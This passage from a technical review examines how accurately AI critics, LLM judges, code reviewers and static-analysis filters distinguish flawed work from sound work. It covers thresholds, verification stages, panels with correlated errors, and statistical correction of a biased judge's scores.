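where p is the share of solutions that are correct, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. If 2% of solutions are correct and f is 5%, a miss rate of 60% means reading about 32 solutions for each correct one. Halving the miss rate brings that down to about 16.

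A model that only accepts or rejects has no threshold to move, so Nie and colleagues ask the same model for a verdict 16 times, use the share of rejections as a suspicion score, and choose the score at which to reject. Extra votes made the score more precise, but the hit rate for a given limit on false alarms soon levelled off. To catch more flaws without more false alarms, they needed a critic that was better at telling flawed work from sound work.

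### Does more information help?

Many earlier code reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, so it had become better at distinguishing real issues from false ones. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. People who rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects judged fewer of the specially trained GPT-5-Codex's comments to be wrong or unimportant. GPT-5 with a standard prompt and only the changed lines made many valuable comments, but also raised many false alarms.

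More computing time had a narrower effect. On the test of known issues, the reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with little computing time. Extra time mostly made its confidence more realistic and reduced false alarms.

Extra information can also make a critic raise more false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested critics that look for invented references in scientific papers. On its own, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41% of the good ones. When it could search three databases of publications, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose from 13% to 43% when it could call a reference-checking program. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, even though every database lacks some real papers.

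The searches improved GPT-5.1's discrimination, raising d' from 1.2 to 1.9, but they also lowered its threshold for flagging references, which cancelled out the gain. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only when several sources lack it or its details are inconsistent, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

They also tried running the reference-checking program first and sending a language model only the entries the program couldn't settle. With Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, this caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. They treat that result as an upper limit because they had developed the program alongside the test.

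Switching a critic to another model may only replace one kind of error with the other. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) examines critics that decide whether an AI agent's work meets each criterion on a list. Switching one of these critics to GPT-5.4 led to about 27 fewer wrong acceptances and about 238 more wrong rejections in each run of the test.

### Checking the critic's findings

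A second check can sort a strict critic's real findings from its false ones. Nie and colleagues reason that finding an error means searching a whole solution, while checking a suspected error means looking closely at one place. Their method, OSVerify, separates the two jobs:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and splits each part again, unless it is already short enough.
2. A proposer examines the whole solution and every part, with the full text in view, and lists anything that might be an error.
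3. A validator judges each suspected error 16 times as unreal, minor or substantial.
4. The solution's suspicion score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one suspected error receives. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches the threshold.

The proposer can raise any number of false alarms because the validator is meant to remove them. The table gives hit rates for the open model gpt-oss-120b with false alarms capped at 5%.

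| Test | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition-level solutions marked by experts) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On Putnam100, these hit rates correspond to a d' of about 1.3, 2.2 and 2.9, so the method improves discrimination. The figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the hit rate. They also chose weak models to imitate problems too hard for the critic to solve.

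With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after they were corrected. Since all 11 papers contained mistakes, these reviews don't show how often the method rejects a sound paper.

Software engineers have long needed such a filter for static analysers, programs such as Coverity that search code for bugs without running it. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) had language models sort an analyser's alerts into real bugs and false alarms. They ran the model several times on each alert and checked whether the verdicts agreed. On one test collection, they also had the model compare its reasoning across runs before choosing a verdict. Three mid-sized reasoning models kept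 at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms on all three collections. One model could often identify one collection's original test cases from memory, so the researchers rely mainly on another collection, for which they had never published their own labels.

Filtering a strict critic's findings in a second stage can remove most of its false alarms and few of its hits. Suppose a strict critic reports one finding on 95% of flawed items and on 60% of sound ones, and its findings on flawed items are real. A filter with Klieber and colleagues' lowest error rates would reduce the hit rate from 95% to 93% and the false alarm rate from 60% to 3%. But a critic that lists many findings gives the filter more chances to fail. If the critic reported five false findings on every sound item and the filter's errors were independent, at least one false finding would survive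 on 23% of the sound items.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that methods combining a language model with further static analysis removed 94–98% of false alarms on Tencent's code while keeping recall high.

Hard evidence makes the filter more trustworthy. Klieber and colleagues also had a model write programs meant to trigger the reported bugs. An automatic check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm, so a program that passes is strong evidence of a real bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) goes further by not letting the language model decide. The model builds a small program around the suspicious code, and a formal analyser tries to prove that the error can't happen there. The system drops the warning only if the proof succeeds and the small program passes its own check. If any doubt remains, the system keeps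 the warning, which risks a false alarm rather than a miss.

### Can a filter create new misses?

A filter that only examines the first critic's findings, such as the meta-verification step in DeepSeekMath-V2, can't recover a flaw that the critic missed. If the first critic also marks parts of the work as correct, it can make a second critic less likely to find a flaw.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with 916 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair had one version with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Language models were given notes that seemed to come from a static analyser when they audited each function. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing.

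The false assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Mammogram readers showed a similar weakness to false assurances when they missed cancers that the computer had left unmarked.

Telling the models to treat the assurances as claims to verify worked in one sample but not in the next. A separate request to check each note against the code worked better. When the researchers then showed the auditor which notes had failed that check, one model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model's rose by about half as much, which could be chance. A filter built for false alarms should therefore also check the first critic's assurances.

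### Panels of critics

An operator can also combine the verdicts of several critics. Suppose three critics each miss 30% of flawed items and reject 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If the panel rejects an item whenever any critic objects, it misses a flaw only when all three miss it, so its miss rate is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. It accepts a sound item only if all three accept it, so its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27.1%. If it rejects an item only when all three object, it misses 65.7% of flawed items and rejects 0.1% of sound ones.

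| Rule for rejecting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 30% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Any of three objects | 2.7% | 27.1% | 2.5 |
| At least two of three object | 21.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |
| All three object | 65.7% | 0.1% | 2.7 |

The voting rule sets the panel's threshold, so a panel can be strict even if its critics are lenient, or the reverse. Jain and colleagues' minority veto works this way. Combining independent opinions also improves discrimination, so d' rises under all three rules.

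That improvement shrinks when the critics share their errors. Suppose all three critics give the same verdict on half the items and judge independently on the other half. The correlation between any two critics' errors is then 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

| Rule for rejecting, with correlated errors | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three objects | 16.4% | 18.6% | 1.9 |
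| At least two of three object | 25.8% | 6.4% | 2.2 |
| All three object | 47.9% | 5.1% | 1.7 |

Changing how many critics must object still makes the panel stricter or more lenient. But the panel tells flawed work from sound work only a little better than a single critic does, or slightly worse if all three must object.

Real panels of language models have correlations of about this size. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The study converts correlation into a number of effective votes,

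effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an r of 0.39, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/r, about 2.6.

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On all three sets of sentences, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, and having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike.

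Newer and more accurate models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only about 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open models, each with two prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

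Diversity alone doesn't make a panel good. A panel that mixed frontier and small models had 3.8 effective votes but was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier models from different companies were right 93.3% of the time. Those three were much better individually than the small models, so a panel's designer has to weigh the models' independence against their individual accuracy.

Verdicts are least independent when they all come from asking one model repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 among repeated verdicts from the same model. Even at 0.66, unlimited repeats would be worth only about 1.5 independent verdicts.

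Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at cases where a different kind of automatic judge was confidently wrong. Language models repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. This may be because the written criterion clearly supported one answer and the human label gave another.

### Adding a different kind of evidence

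Running code gives a panel of AI judges evidence that they can't get from reading it. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven language models vote on whether programs were correct. The labels came from a full set of tests that the judges didn't see.

| Vote | Broken programs accepted | Working programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5–2 or wider | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| 4–3 | 53.6% | 33.7% |

On 4–3 votes, the panel's d' was about 0.3, so it could barely tell working programs from broken ones. These are also the only votes that replacing one judge can overturn. For these programs, which made up 16% of the total, Shu therefore ran a fifth of the tests and used the result in place of the majority vote. Accuracy over all programs rose from 82.4% to 85.6%.

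The partial tests had an advantage because they were among the tests that defined a correct program, so they could never reject one. Even with these tests, the panel did worse than its best single member (87.2%) or the partial tests alone (87.6%). An operator who can identify the best critic, or run the tests on everything, may not need the panel.

### Correcting a biased critic's average

When an operator only needs to know how good a model's answers are on average, the critic can stay as strict or lenient as it is, because a simple formula removes the bias from its overall score. The formula treats "correct" as the positive class, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the critic accepts (one minus its false alarm rate). Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects (called the hit rate elsewhere in this discussion).

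Solving Jain and colleagues' equation for the share of work that is really correct gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

true rate = (observed acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The critic in Lee and colleagues' earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If it accepts 60% of one model's answers, the true rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. If it accepts 66% of another model's answers, the true rate is 60%. The critic's uncorrected scores therefore show a gap of 6 points between the models when the real gap is 10.

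The correction fixes the average but doesn't change any individual verdict. Of 100 answers from the first model, the critic accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong answers, and rejects 35 wrong and 5 correct ones. The formula recovers the total of 50 correct answers, but it doesn't show which 15 of the 60 accepted answers are wrong.

The formula uses the critic's sensitivity and specificity, which the operator has to estimate from answers that people have labelled, and the division magnifies any error in those estimates. With 100 correct and 100 wrong labelled answers, the critic above and a true rate of 50%, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval about 18 points wide, however many unlabelled answers the critic marks. They narrow the interval by labelling a small pilot sample first, then using more of the remaining labels where the critic's errors add most to the uncertainty.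 When sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 100%, the critic accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones, so the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is useless.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) address cases with few human labels. They estimate the model's failure rate and the critic's two rates together, and keep the critic's rates within ranges that the labelled answers make plausible. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates steadier. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when they also allowed the critic's rates to vary with its confidence.

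The labels can be doubtful, especially for false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of AI judges to score reviews of papers, some of which contained planted flaws. The judges' verdicts on whether a review had caught a planted flaw had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. Their verdicts on whether a complaint about a clean paper was spurious had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.58, because the judges had no list of planted flaws to consult. An estimate of how often a critic invents flaws may therefore be much less reliable than an estimate of how often it misses them.

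The correction also assumes that the critic's rates are the same for the answers it scores as for the labelled ones. It still works if the share of correct answers changes, but not if the wrong answers become more convincing. Suppose the second model's mistakes are more plausible, so the critic's specificity on them is 60% instead of 70%. If the critic accepts 66% of the model's answers, then 52% are correct, but an operator using the old specificity would report 60%.
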